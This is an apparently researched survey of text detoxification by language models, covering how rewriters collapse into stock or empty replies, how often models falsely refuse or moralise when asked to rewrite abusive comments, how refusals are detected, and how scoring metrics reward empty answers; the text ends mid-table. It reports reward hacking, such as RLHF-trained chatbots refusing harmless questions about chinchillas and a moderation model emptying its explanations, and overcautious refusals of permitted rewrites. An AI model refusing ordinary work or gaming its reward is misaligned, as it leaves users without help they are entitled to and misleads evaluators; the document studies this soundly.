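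People checked the replies only for safety, not for quality. The "acceptability" score came from a model trained to judge grammar, and the "engagingness" score came from a model trained on the sentiment of film reviews, so a cheerful platitude could score well on both.

TEMP kept more information when it handled bookings, where it grouped replies by their function, such as asking what kind of hotel the user wanted. A replacement is less likely to be empty if it has to serve the same function as the original. With one booking system, TEMP cut the share of dialogues containing an unsafe reply from 0.9% to 0.3%, while the system's success rate fell only from 72.0% to 71.5%. However, the researchers had inserted the abuse into clean replies themselves, so it was probably easier to remove than real abuse.

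The model learned to imitate common replies without any toxicity reward. Such replies are often generic, as chatbot researchers had found in the 2010s.

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to give stock replies. *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* (2022) describes fine-tuning the chatbot DialoGPT to change the subject when a conversation was likely to provoke an unsafe reply. The training replies began with a line like "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and then suggested a topic, such as Hollywood.

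### Avoiding toxicity by losing the thread

A detoxifier can also avoid abuse by writing something irrelevant. Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, added a layer to GPT-2 and trained it to separate toxic from non-toxic text in the model's internal representations. For each possible next token, their system, ADLM, calculates a non-toxic score o and a toxic score t. If t is higher, it changes the token's score to

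o′ = o + α(o − t),

with α = 4 in the main experiment. For example, if o is 2 and t is 3, the new score is −2. This makes the token about 55 times less likely relative to a token whose score didn't change.

On toxic prompts, Kwak and colleagues' detoxifier, ADLM, cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 0.88 to 0.12, but perplexity rose from 59 to 160. They attribute the rise mostly to the model "generating incoherent text sequences to avoid toxic language", but argue that higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse text. Human raters judged ADLM's writing more fluent than that of two rival detoxifiers, although fluent sentences can still be incoherent together.

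The samples have this problem. After the prompt "A woman has been jailed for life for killing her husband", ADLM continues, "for a picture. He wanted to buy a bicycle and had to commit." Another prompt begins a sentence about musical instruments and recording equipment, and in ADLM's continuation these will "have no choice but to respond to Ms. Granger's report". Neither continuation is a stock phrase and both contain plenty of specific detail, so they resemble the irrelevant sentence about museum opening hours more than "I don't know".

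Distinct-n misses this failure completely. ADLM's distinct-2 was 0.89, compared with 0.88 for ordinary GPT-2, because nonsense can be as varied as sense.

Detoxification may not explain every odd sample, since this was the smallest version of GPT-2 and it also produced rambling text before the change. The unmodified model's continuation of the jailed woman's story involves "a small jar of chicken wings". But perplexity also rose with the strength of the detoxification. Without a safeguard that kept the new layer close to an earlier version, the toxicity figure fell further, to 0.08, and perplexity reached 192. Kwak and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied α. These results are better evidence than the samples alone that detoxification is linked to worse text.

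They also tested ADLM on conversations from Reddit. Offensive replies fell from 64% to 7%, while replies that neither agreed nor disagreed with the conversation rose from 38% to 60%. They counted this rise as an improvement, which it often will be, because chatbots commonly cause offence by agreeing with abusive comments. But evasive replies also take no position, and some of the published ones say very little. When given a long complaint about people who have opinions on wars but refuse to read, ADLM replied only "Open book perhaps."

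### Refusing to discuss chinchillas

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning can produce more obvious non-answers. It studies the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, in which a reward model learns which of two replies people prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that the model scores highly. The paper lists overly cautious replies as one form of reward hacking.

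In one example, a user who was thinking of getting a chinchilla asked for information. The chatbot answered normally before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it apologised, refused on ethical grounds and advised the user to look after their mental health. It gave similar lectures to users who asked about the value of imported cars and how to put out food for wild deer. These refusals repeatedly advise users to "reach out for help and support", and they are long, so a developer who watched only for shorter replies would miss them.

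When the researchers added a KL penalty, the chatbot answered all three questions. This result fits the theory, which predicts that the penalty works well if the starting model rarely gives the stock reply. The result also suggests that the refusals came from optimizing the reward too strongly, since the chatbot could still answer.

However, the reward came from a general preference model, trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than from a toxicity classifier. Refusing is often the better reply to a harmful request, and the reward model may have overgeneralised from such cases. Miao and colleagues used the examples to illustrate the weaknesses of a standard method they wanted to improve, so the examples don't show how often that method refused harmless questions.

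### Which cases show a learned shortcut?

The clearest example comes from content moderation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that wrote an explanation followed by a true-or-false verdict, and was rewarded only for getting the verdict right. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became "semantically empty". The researchers concluded that the model was going straight to the verdict without reasoning. Some of the shrinkage may have come from a length bias in the training algorithm, which they also adjusted. The example is still clear because they knew what the reward measured and saw the explanations become emptier as training went on.

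The moderation example shows that the mechanism is real, but not that detoxifiers suffer from it, because a moderation model's explanation only helps it reach a verdict, while a detoxifier's text is the product itself. The table lists the cases from most to least direct evidence of a model learning a shortcut. It includes the 2022 test in which Faal and colleagues trained a detoxifier on a toxicity reward without a penalty for drift.

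| Study | What went wrong | What the method encouraged | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* | Explanations nearly disappeared | Correct verdicts | Not a detoxifier |
| Miao and colleagues | Refusals of harmless questions | High scores from a preference model | Selected examples, and not a toxicity reward |
| Faal and colleagues | Repeated fragments of words | Low toxicity scores | May be a general breakdown in training |
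| Kwak and colleagues | Incoherent continuations | Avoiding words typical of toxic text | No reward to exploit, and the original model also rambled |
| Shao and colleagues | More short outputs and less variety | Imitating cleaned comments | Short training texts may explain the short outputs |
| Liang and colleagues | Repeated stock phrases | Imitating common replies | The model did what it was taught |

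Faal and colleagues' test is the only one of these in which a toxicity classifier directly rewarded a detoxifier, and the detoxifier produced gibberish rather than "I don't know". It is weaker evidence than the chinchilla refusals because unstable training often produces gibberish, while a fluent refusal is more likely to have been favoured by the reward.

A chatbot trained directly on a toxicity score would be a better test. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) trained two, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, with a hate-speech classifier as the reward. It measured the toxicity of their replies with Perspective, but a lower score would be expected whether the models had learned to reply politely or to say nothing. Telling these apart would require saving replies to the same messages throughout training and checking whether the replies still addressed the messages. The set should include ordinary questions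 as well as hateful messages, because a model that has learned to give one safe reply to everything will give it to both.

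## How often do language models refuse to rewrite, and how are refusals detected?

In a January 2026 study, language models refused about 3% to 32% of requests to detoxify English comments. The rate depends on the model, the comments, and whether a rewrite with a lecture attached counts as a refusal.

### Why a model refuses to remove abuse

A request to detoxify a comment combines a harmless instruction with harmful text, and a safety-trained model that reacts to the text rather than the instruction will decline it. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, make the distinction precise. For an input x, which contains both the instruction and the comment, t(x) is 1 if the comment is toxic, and g(x) is 1 if the request itself is unacceptable, for example because it incites harm. For an output y, r(y) is 1 if y is a refusal. If M(x)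 is the model's output, the false refusals are

F = { x : g(x) = 0 and r(M(x)) = 1 }.

This definition doesn't include the toxicity t(x). Users request a rewrite because the comment is abusive, so the abuse can't be a reason to decline.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports the same problem in a system that translates comments before checking them for toxicity. Safety-trained models sometimes refused to translate the toxic comments the system needed to find. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples lowered its refusal rate in every language.

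A toxicity score doesn't penalise the resulting apology. *TriEval* (2026) asked four chatbots to write a message telling someone they were worthless, and assigned a toxicity score of 0.05 to replies like "I'm sorry, but I'm not able to help with that". Refusing was right in that case, but a rewriter that returned the same apology would receive a reward of 0.95 under the formula 1 − h(y), more than the 0.80 for the faithful rewrite in the earlier example.

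### Nine models and a one-line prompt

Im and colleagues took about 20,000 toxic comments from Davidson, 15,000 from ParaDetox and 12,000 from HateXplain, all English datasets. They gave the comments to nine models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, with default settings and a single instruction: "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." The request was always acceptable, so every refusal was a false refusal.

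They counted both full and partial refusals. In a full refusal, the model declines. In a partial refusal, it rewrites the comment but adds safety warnings or moralising. If s(y) is 1 when an output contains such additions, the partial refusals are

P = { x : r(M(x)) = 0 and s(M(x)) = 1 }.

A partial refusal to rewrite the comment about the update that deletes saved files might be a faithful rewrite followed by "Please remember to treat developers with respect." Few users would want to post that, but it still contains the bug report, so it isn't a degenerate safe answer. The published rates count full and partial refusals together, so they overstate how often the content was lost.

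On Davidson, refusal rates ran from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B to 16.9% for Mistral. On ParaDetox, they ran from 3.7% for Mixtral to 20.1% for Gemma 3 27B. HateXplain had the highest rates, with 19.4% for GPT-3.5, 26.4% for Mistral and 32.5% for Mixtral. Mixtral refused least often on ParaDetox but most often on HateXplain, so a model's refusal rate on one dataset is a poor guide to its rate on another.

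Im and colleagues think models refuse to rewrite HateXplain comments at high rates because the comments often name social groups explicitly. This is plausible, though the datasets differ in other ways. Refused comments were usually more toxic than average. Length and grammatical complexity had little effect on refusals.

They conclude that swear words matter less than overall toxicity, partly because only about 20% of the refused HateXplain comments contained any. But that figure is inconclusive without the share of all HateXplain comments that contain swear words. If that share were only 10%, comments with swear words would be refused more than twice as often as those without.

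### How accurate are these rates?

The rates come from Phi-4, a Microsoft language model that classified each output as a successful rewrite or as containing unnecessary moral advice. To check it, two people labelled 100 outputs that Phi-4 had flagged as refusals and 100 that it hadn't. Phi-4's labels matched their consensus on 87% of these outputs, while the two people agreed with each other on 94.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 for Phi-4 and 0.88 for the people.

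An agreement of 87%, or about 26 disagreements in 200, leaves a lot of room for error when refusals are uncommon. Suppose Phi-4 flags 10% of a model's outputs. If all 26 disagreements were false alarms, the true refusal rate would be about 7%. If they were all refusals that Phi-4 missed, 26% of the unflagged outputs would be refusals too, and the true rate would be about 33%. The true rate is probably between these extremes, but small differences between models in this study don't mean much.

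Partial refusals are probably the hardest to judge. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two people agreed on 97% of full refusals but only 49% of partial ones. The study's automatic classifier scored above 92% overall but only 53–55% on partial refusals.

### Whose complaints disappear?

Im and colleagues also had Phi-4 label the social groups that each comment mentioned, and checked which were over-represented among the refusals. For a category c, let n_c be the number of refused comments and N_c the number of all comments, with n and N as the totals across categories. The bias ratio is

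R_c = (n_c / n) / (N_c / N).

Rearranging gives (n_c / N_c) / (n / N), which is the refusal rate for the category divided by the overall refusal rate. This reading is approximate because a comment can belong to several categories. The last column of the table multiplies each ratio by an illustrative overall refusal rate of 10%.

| Category | Mean bias ratio | Refusal rate if the overall rate were 10% |
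|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 16.3% |
| Religion | 1.49 | 14.9% |
| Political ideology | 1.36 | 13.6% |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 8.1% |

Models refused to rewrite comments about nationality roughly twice as often as comments about gender and sex. All nine models showed this pattern, with values from 1.22 to 1.94 for nationality and from 0.73 to 0.90 for gender and sex.

If a platform posts whatever the rewriter returns, people who write angrily about nationality, religion or politics are the most likely to have their comments replaced by an apology. Many comments in these datasets attack a group, but some abusive comments would be worth keeping, such as one from someone who swears while describing how a landlord turned them away because of their nationality. The study doesn't show how often models refuse such complaints. It also doesn't separate topic from toxicity, so models may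 refuse comments about nationality more often partly because those comments are harsher.

Im and colleagues repeated the test with five of the models in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean. Refusal rates were mostly lower than in English, but Gemma 2 9B refused to rewrite more than 40% of the Spanish comments. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese comments, which the researchers attribute to models failing to recognise abuse in Chinese rather than to better detoxification. A method that translates comments into another language and back cut one model's refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%.

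### Do newer models refuse less?

Developers have since replaced all nine models with newer ones. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) report some refusal rates for newer models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics such as abortion and feminism. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna refused 0.45% of the time, seven others refused between 0.32% and 1.85%, and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, refused 8.89%.

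These rates are much lower than those for detoxification, but the task was different, only some of the posts were offensive, and Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't count moralising as refusal. If 5% of the posts were offensive and gpt-5.6-luna refused only offensive posts, it would have refused 9% of them, which is well within the range that Im and colleagues found.

*AraDetox* (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write eight detoxified versions of each of 10,500 Arabic posts. Both models still occasionally refused to rewrite highly offensive posts. The researchers treated refusals as invalid, tried again, and revised their prompts to make refusals rarer. This is sensible for building a dataset, but the finished dataset can't be used to measure how often the models refused. The refusal rate of current models on abusive comments is therefore still uncertain.

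The AraDetox prompts also had to discourage summaries and replies written from an outside observer's point of view, such as "The writer is unhappy with a software update" (an invented example). This reply is non-toxic and contains no apology, but it only describes the comment and omits the deleted files.

### Searching for phrases

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", though somebody has to write the list, and it may suit only one model. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat texts, then read the replies and made a separate list for each model. The GPT-4.1 list includes "I can't repeat", "I cannot repeat" and "I cannot directly repeat". It has "I'm sorry, but" twice, apparently because an apostrophe can be straight or curly. The list for DeepSeek's Chinese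 replies includes the error message "Content Exists Risk", which appears when a filter blocks the request.

Phrase lists usually have high precision (most of the replies they flag are refusals), but their recall (the share of all refusals they find) can be poor. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a standard list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. Precision was 93%, but recall was 56%. The list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in less direct language. A phrase list did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it matched human labels on 90% of replies. A classifier called WildGuard matched them on 96.3%.

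Searching for refusal phrases also causes more false alarms in rewriting than in ordinary chat. "I'm sorry, but this update deletes saved files" is a polite and faithful rewrite of the running example, but a search for "I'm sorry, but" would flag it as a refusal.

### Training a classifier

A trained classifier can learn what refusals have in common instead of relying on exact words. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) used one to filter refusals out of training data generated by nine language models, even though its prompt, adapted from DetoxLLM's, told the models to return only the rewritten text. Any refusals left in the data would have taught a rewriter trained on it to apologise. The finished dataset has 16,000 pairs of toxic and detoxified texts in German, French, Spanish and Russian.

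The filter is a version of XLM-R, a small multilingual language model, trained to tell answers from refusals. The training requests came from a large collection of chatbot conversations, and Gemini Flash 1.5 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote both an answer and a polite refusal to each request. The filter's model card, on s-nlp's Hugging Face account, gives an accuracy of 99.3%, with 98.8% precision and 99.5% recall.

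Those figures are for synthetic replies like the ones the filter was trained on. It learned to distinguish refusals from chatbot answers, not from rewritten insults, and the refusals in its training data came from a prompt that asked for politeness and an explanation. It may be less reliable on a curt refusal or a vague rewrite. Moskovskiy and colleagues also ranked the remaining rewrites by style accuracy multiplied by content similarity, which should rank any refusals the filter missed lower.

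Training data strongly affects how well a classifier detects refusals, as shown by a comparison in natong19's model card *refusal_classifier*, which tests several classifiers on the same 5,800 replies, half of them refusals. The card's own classifier found 99% of the refusals, but its training data closely resembled the test set. Minos, an independent classifier, found 96%. One from the security company ProtectAI found only 23%, although 99% of the replies it flagged were refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbots, lists the ProtectAI classifier as an available tool but warns that such models may not recognise a particular application's refusals.

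A classifier trained on relevant examples can detect more refusals than a phrase list. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, trained one on replies from the Chinese model Qwen. It flagged 29.5% of Qwen's replies in a validation set, while their phrase list flagged 24.5%. They read 100 replies that only the classifier had flagged, and 98 were refusals. The extra detections were therefore mostly right, but this check does not measure how many refusals both methods missed.

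### Asking a language model to judge

Tsirtsis and colleagues tried detecting refusals by phrase matching and found that a language-model judge worked better, though they published no error rate for either method. They gave the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, each output and the question "could the text itself be a social media post?" If it could, the output isn't a refusal, even if it moralises. An output is a refusal if it apologises to the user, explains why the model won't comply, or is empty or gibberish. They queried the judge twice about each output and counted a refusal if the judge called it one either time.

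This test suits rewriting because it checks whether the output is the right kind of text. It correctly accepts "I'm sorry, but this update deletes saved files" and rejects "I'm sorry, but I can't help with offensive content." It also seems to cause few false alarms. When the models drafted posts from short arguments, the judge flagged only 0.07% of Gemma 3 27B's outputs, so at most 0.07% of those outputs were false alarms. The number of refusals it missed is unknown.

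Other judges use stricter rules. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to decide whether a reply delivered what the user had requested, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or agree to comply and then don't. GPT-5.5 matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a "soft deflection" with no substantive content as a refusal, since it gives the user no answer to act on.

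Judges cost more than phrase searches, so *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) combines the two. A short reply with a refusal phrase counts as a refusal, and a substantive reply without one counts as compliance. Mixed cases, such as a refusal phrase followed by a long offer of help, go to the judge. However, a platitude without a refusal phrase may never reach the judge.

### What each method misses

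The table shows illustrative verdicts from four methods on the empty or irrelevant outputs from the running example. The last column assumes a judge that sees the original comment and counts soft deflections as refusals.

| Output | Phrase list | Trained refusal classifier | "Could it be a post?" judge | Judge with the original comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with offensive content." | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
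| "I don't know." | Missed | Uncertain | Probably missed | Caught |
| "Updates can be frustrating, and everyone has an opinion." | Missed | Probably missed | Missed | Probably caught |
| "The museum opens at nine on Sundays." | Missed | Probably missed | Missed | Caught |
| "Saved whoever it update files this shipped deletes." | Missed | Uncertain | Caught | Caught |
| (nothing) | Missed | Uncertain | Caught | Caught |

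A list of refusal phrases detects only refusals. One could add "I don't know" to it and check for empty strings with one line of code, but no list can cover every platitude. The post test also catches gibberish and empty replies, but it passes "Updates can be frustrating, and everyone has an opinion" because that is a good social media post. The judge that Tsirtsis and colleagues used receives only the output, so, like a toxicity classifier, it cannot tell whether a platitude has replaced the original message.

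Giving the judge the original comment should help, but judges are less reliable on vague replies than on plain refusals. Li and colleagues' judge also looked for a "statement of principle", defined as a general moral platitude that ignores the details of the request. It agreed with the human labels on 96% of replies, but kappa was only 0.65. Such platitudes were rare, so a judge that never reported one would also have agreed most of the time. The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) sorted replies into help, deflection and outright refusal almost as people did, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.93. The kappas fell to 0.59 and 0.51 for whether a reply had engaged with the case, and the judge consistently erred towards saying that it had. A judge with that bias could easily accept the platitude about updates.

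## Which automatic scores expose an empty answer?

The joint score J combines style accuracy, content similarity and fluency. When a rewriter returns "I don't know", content similarity falls while the other two scores rise. J is still enough to detect a plain stock reply, but it works less well on platitudes that stay on topic, and it doesn't apply to chatbot replies, which have no source text.

### Scoring the running example

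The table gives illustrative scores for four outputs for the comment about the update that deletes saved files.

| Output | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Platitude about updates | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| "I don't know." | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Toxic near-copy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Because J multiplies the three scores, "I don't know" gets less than a quarter of the faithful rewrite's score. If a developer averaged the three scores instead, the stock reply would get 0.71, about four fifths of the rewrite's 0.87.

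Under J, attempting a rewrite can also score higher on average than giving the stock reply, even if most attempts fail. Suppose a rewriter produces the faithful rewrite with probability q and the near-copy otherwise. Its average J is 0.65q + 0.09(1 − q), which exceeds the stock reply's 0.15 once q is above about 10%. With style accuracy alone, its average is 0.80q + 0.10(1 − q), which is at most 0.80 and so always below the stock reply's 0.99.

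### Why fluency scores favour stock phrases

Many researchers measure fluency with perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text:

PPL(y) = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | earlier tokens) ).

Perplexity is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token. The tokens of "I don't know" might have a typical probability of 0.30, which gives a perplexity of 3.3. A sentence about an update that deletes saved files is just as grammatical but harder to predict. If its tokens have a typical probability of 0.05, its perplexity is 20.

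The website of TextDetox, which runs detoxification competitions, describes the fluency score as inverse perplexity. When J multiplies non-toxicity, similarity and this fluency score, a stock reply can score higher than a faithful rewrite despite its low similarity. With illustrative figures, the faithful rewrite would get J = 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.034 and the stock reply 0.99 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. The competitions used other fluency measures in 2024 and 2025, so this probably didn't affect their results.

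Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, surveyed 23 papers on style transfer. Ten measured fluency, nine of them with perplexity. They objected that perplexity has no upper limit and that unnatural sentences made of common words often score well on it. They replaced it with a classifier trained on sentences that people had labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. With this classifier, a stock reply no longer scores better for being predictable, but "I don't know" still passes because it is acceptable English.

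Perplexity is also a poor guide to what people consider fluent. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of English detoxification outputs. The correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation for GPT-4's fluency ratings was only slightly higher, at 0.16.

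ChrF, the fluency term in the 2024 competition's joint score (J), lowers the score of "I don't know" because it measures overlap with a human rewrite. But Protasov and colleagues found that ChrF had almost no correlation with human fluency ratings in five of nine languages.

### When averages hide empty answers

Multiplying the scores helps only if you do it for each output before averaging. To show this, Krishna and colleagues built a deliberately useless system for changing sentences between formal and informal English. It copied 40% of its inputs unchanged and returned random sentences in the target style for the rest. The table compares it with UNMT and DLSM, two leading systems of the time. Scores are out of 100.

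| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Averaged, then combined | J for each sentence, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every input | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copies or answers at random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

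The "averaged, then combined" column is the cube root of the product of the three averages. By this measure, the useless system narrowly beat both real ones. On a second task, imitating Shakespeare, it beat UNMT but not DLSM. When Krishna and colleagues calculated J for each sentence before averaging, the useless system fell far behind on both tasks.

Suppose a detoxifier copies half of the toxic comments it receives and answers the other half with unrelated harmless sentences, and every output is fluent. Each copy has a style accuracy of 0 and a similarity of 1, while each unrelated sentence has a style accuracy of 1 and a similarity of 0. Both scores average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. J is 0 because it multiplies the scores for each output before averaging, and each product is 0.

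A system that made every comment half as toxic and kept half of its meaning would have the same two averages, and its J really would be 0.25. Corpus-level averages therefore can't distinguish the two systems, which matters for rewriters that leave mild comments alone and replace the worst ones with a stock phrase. In 2020, only three of the 23 surveyed papers guarded against this by combining scores for each sentence.

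Krishna and colleagues also scored style and fluency as pass or fail, whereas detoxification researchers usually multiply by a probability. Suppose all the outputs in the running example are fluent and all except the near-copy pass on style. The faithful rewrite then scores 0.85, the stock reply 0.15 and the near-copy 0. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the stock reply gains nothing from being slightly less toxic than the faithful rewrite.

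### How similar are unrelated sentences?

The half-and-half example assumes that unrelated sentences have a similarity of 0. In practice the figure is usually higher, and one can estimate it from the results for the useless system. It copied 40% of the inputs, and copies had an average similarity of 80.1 to the human rewrites. If s is the average for the random sentences, then

0.4 × 80.1 + 0.6 × s = 38.9,

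so s is about 11, or 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same calculation with J gives about 0.09 for a random sentence. For the Shakespeare task, where the system copied half of the inputs, the similarity of a random sentence comes out at only 0.03.

A harder test, style transfer between Shakespeare and tweets, suggests a higher similarity score for unrelated sentences. UNMT and DLSM often ignored the input's meaning completely, but their outputs still averaged about 0.20 similarity to the inputs. Some of those outputs presumably kept part of the meaning, so unrelated sentences probably score below 0.20 on average.

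These figures come from one embedding model, and other models' scores fall in different ranges. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity for a set of Hebrew sentence pairs of 0.65 when comparing word sequences and 0.94 when using a multilingual language model. A similarity of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the same model scores unrelated text.

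A stock reply with style and fluency scores of 0.99 has a J of about 0.98 times its similarity score. Its J would therefore be about 0.10 with a similarity floor of 0.10, but 0.39 with a floor of 0.40, which is 60% of the faithful rewrite's J. A developer can measure the floor by scoring the similarity of "I don't know" to every comment in the test set and taking the average, b. Rescaling similarity as (SIM − b)/(1 − b) then lowers the stock reply's score to about 0. With b = 0.15, the faithful rewrite's similarity falls only from 0.85 to 0.82.

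The 2025 detoxification competition had no baseline that always returned the same harmless sentence. Such a baseline would have shown how high an empty answer could score. According to PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), the organisers' baselines copied the input, deleted listed toxic words, translated the text to a language with a good detoxifier and back, or prompted a language model.

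### The 2025 competition's score

The 2025 competition changed all three parts of J to take human rewrites into account. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* sets out the formulas. For a source x, an output y and a human rewrite g, similarity became

SIM = 0.4 · cos(x, y) + 0.6 · cos(g, y),

where cos is the cosine similarity between embeddings from a model called LaBSE. Suppose that the faithful rewrite in the running example has a similarity of 0.95 to a human rewrite and the near-copy has 0.85. Both then get a SIM of 0.91, so the near-copy loses its advantage. "I don't know" resembles neither the source nor the human rewrite, so its score stays at about 0.15.

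The fluency term comes from xCOMET, a model built to judge machine translation. It takes the source, the output and the human rewrite as input, so it also partly measures meaning. A stock reply should therefore lose points on both this term and the similarity term. Protasov and colleagues tested J without the similarity term, leaving only xCOMET and toxicity, and this version had the highest correlation with human ratings in four of nine languages.

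The toxicity term is more puzzling. If p(y) is the probability that an output is non-toxic, the printed formula is

STA = ½ [ p(y) + the share of human rewrites g for which p(y) ≤ p(g) ].

As printed, the inequality gives the second half of the score to outputs that are no more harmless than the human rewrite. PAN's description agrees, but *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* explains the term as a penalty for being more toxic than human rewrites, which would require the opposite inequality. The table shows how much the direction of the inequality changes the score, using an illustrative human rewrite with p(g) = 0.80.

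| Output | p(y) | STA as printed | STA with the inequality reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "I don't know." | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Toxic near-copy | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The printed version halves the stock reply's style score but gives the near-copy far too high a score. The results suggest that the organisers may have used it. They later rescored all the entries with a language-model judge, replacing p in the formula with the judge's toxicity score. Copying the toxic inputs unchanged scored 0.432 on average across nine languages, more than half of the 0.820 that human rewrites received. With the inequality reversed, a copy should score close to 0. Another possible explanation is that the judge, which was trained on comparisons of two texts, treats identical texts as a tie and gives the copy half the maximum score.

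Whatever the cause, the competition scored copies much higher than the 0.09 in the running example. PAN told participants to replace missing outputs, for example with the original input, because gaps would break the submission. A system that returned nothing could therefore receive the score for a copy.

Protasov and colleagues describe a version of the toxicity term that compares the output with both the source and a human rewrite. An output gets 0 if it is more toxic than the source and 1 if it is at least as harmless as the human rewrite. "I don't know" and a faithful rewrite that matches the human one would both get 1, so an output gains nothing by being blander than the human rewrite. In every language except English, this version agreed with human toxicity judgments better than the classifier's score alone did.

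### Do these scores agree with people?

The benchmark by Protasov and colleagues is the largest test of detoxification scores. It uses 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages, rewritten by up to 20 systems, giving 16,600 pairs. Native speakers rated each output's fluency, said whether it kept the meaning, and compared its toxicity with the source's. The older J score, which uses ChrF to measure fluency, correlated least with the combined human ratings in every language.

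The new similarity formula, which gives 60% of the weight to a human rewrite, was less successful. In five languages, plain similarity between source and output had the highest correlation with human judgments of meaning. Protasov and colleagues suspect that raters favoured outputs that stayed close to the original wording. A developer without human rewrites can therefore use a simple comparison with the source to detect empty answers.

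Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) argue in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that similarity scores look good on ordinary system outputs because the successful outputs happen to resemble the source. So they built 500 test cases where this isn't true. For each source sentence, one output kept the content but changed the wording heavily, while the other stayed close to the original wording but contained a mistake, such as a swapped, missing or invented fact. In one case, a lunch between the presidents of China and Brazil became a lunch with Brazil's first lady.

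The table shows how well several measures correlated with human ratings of content preservation. BLEU counts shared word sequences, BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, and BLEURT is a trained model. The first column covers five datasets on other kinds of rewriting, such as simplification, and the second covers the 50 detoxification cases among the 500.

| Measure | Ordinary outputs (Pauli and colleagues) | Detoxification with planted errors (Pauli and colleagues) | English detoxification (Mukherjee and colleagues) |
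|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.45 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.28 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Language-model judge | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

Embedding similarity computed with LaBSE was useful on the competition's test cases but useless on those used by Pauli and colleagues. Across all 500 of their cases, its correlation with human ratings was 0.01, compared with 0.82 for the judge, Llama 3 70B.

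Despite these results, embedding similarity could still catch "I don't know". The planted errors are hard to detect because the bad outputs share most of their words with the source, whereas a stock reply shares neither its words nor its meaning. The greater risk is that a good rewrite with very different wording will score no better than a platitude. For example, "Saved files vanish after installing this release, which should never have gone out" reports the bug, which the platitude doesn't do. But with illustrative scores of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.95, its J is 0.47, hardly above the platitude's 0.43.

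Combining weak scores can also make evaluation worse. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the best traditional measures for each of style, content and fluency. For English detoxification, this mean had a correlation of −0.04 with overall human ratings, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4's overall rating. The fluency component probably lowered the correlation, since perplexity was almost unrelated to the human ratings.

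### A rewriter that wrote "Please be kind"

One entry in the 2025 competition shows how a similarity score can reveal generic rewrites. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that marks toxic words, rewrites the text and passes the result to a toxicity classifier. If the classifier puts the probability of toxicity above 0.5, the system rewrites the text again. The second rewrite was sometimes a generic line such as "Please be kind", whatever the comment had been about.

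| English system | STA | SIM | STA × SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
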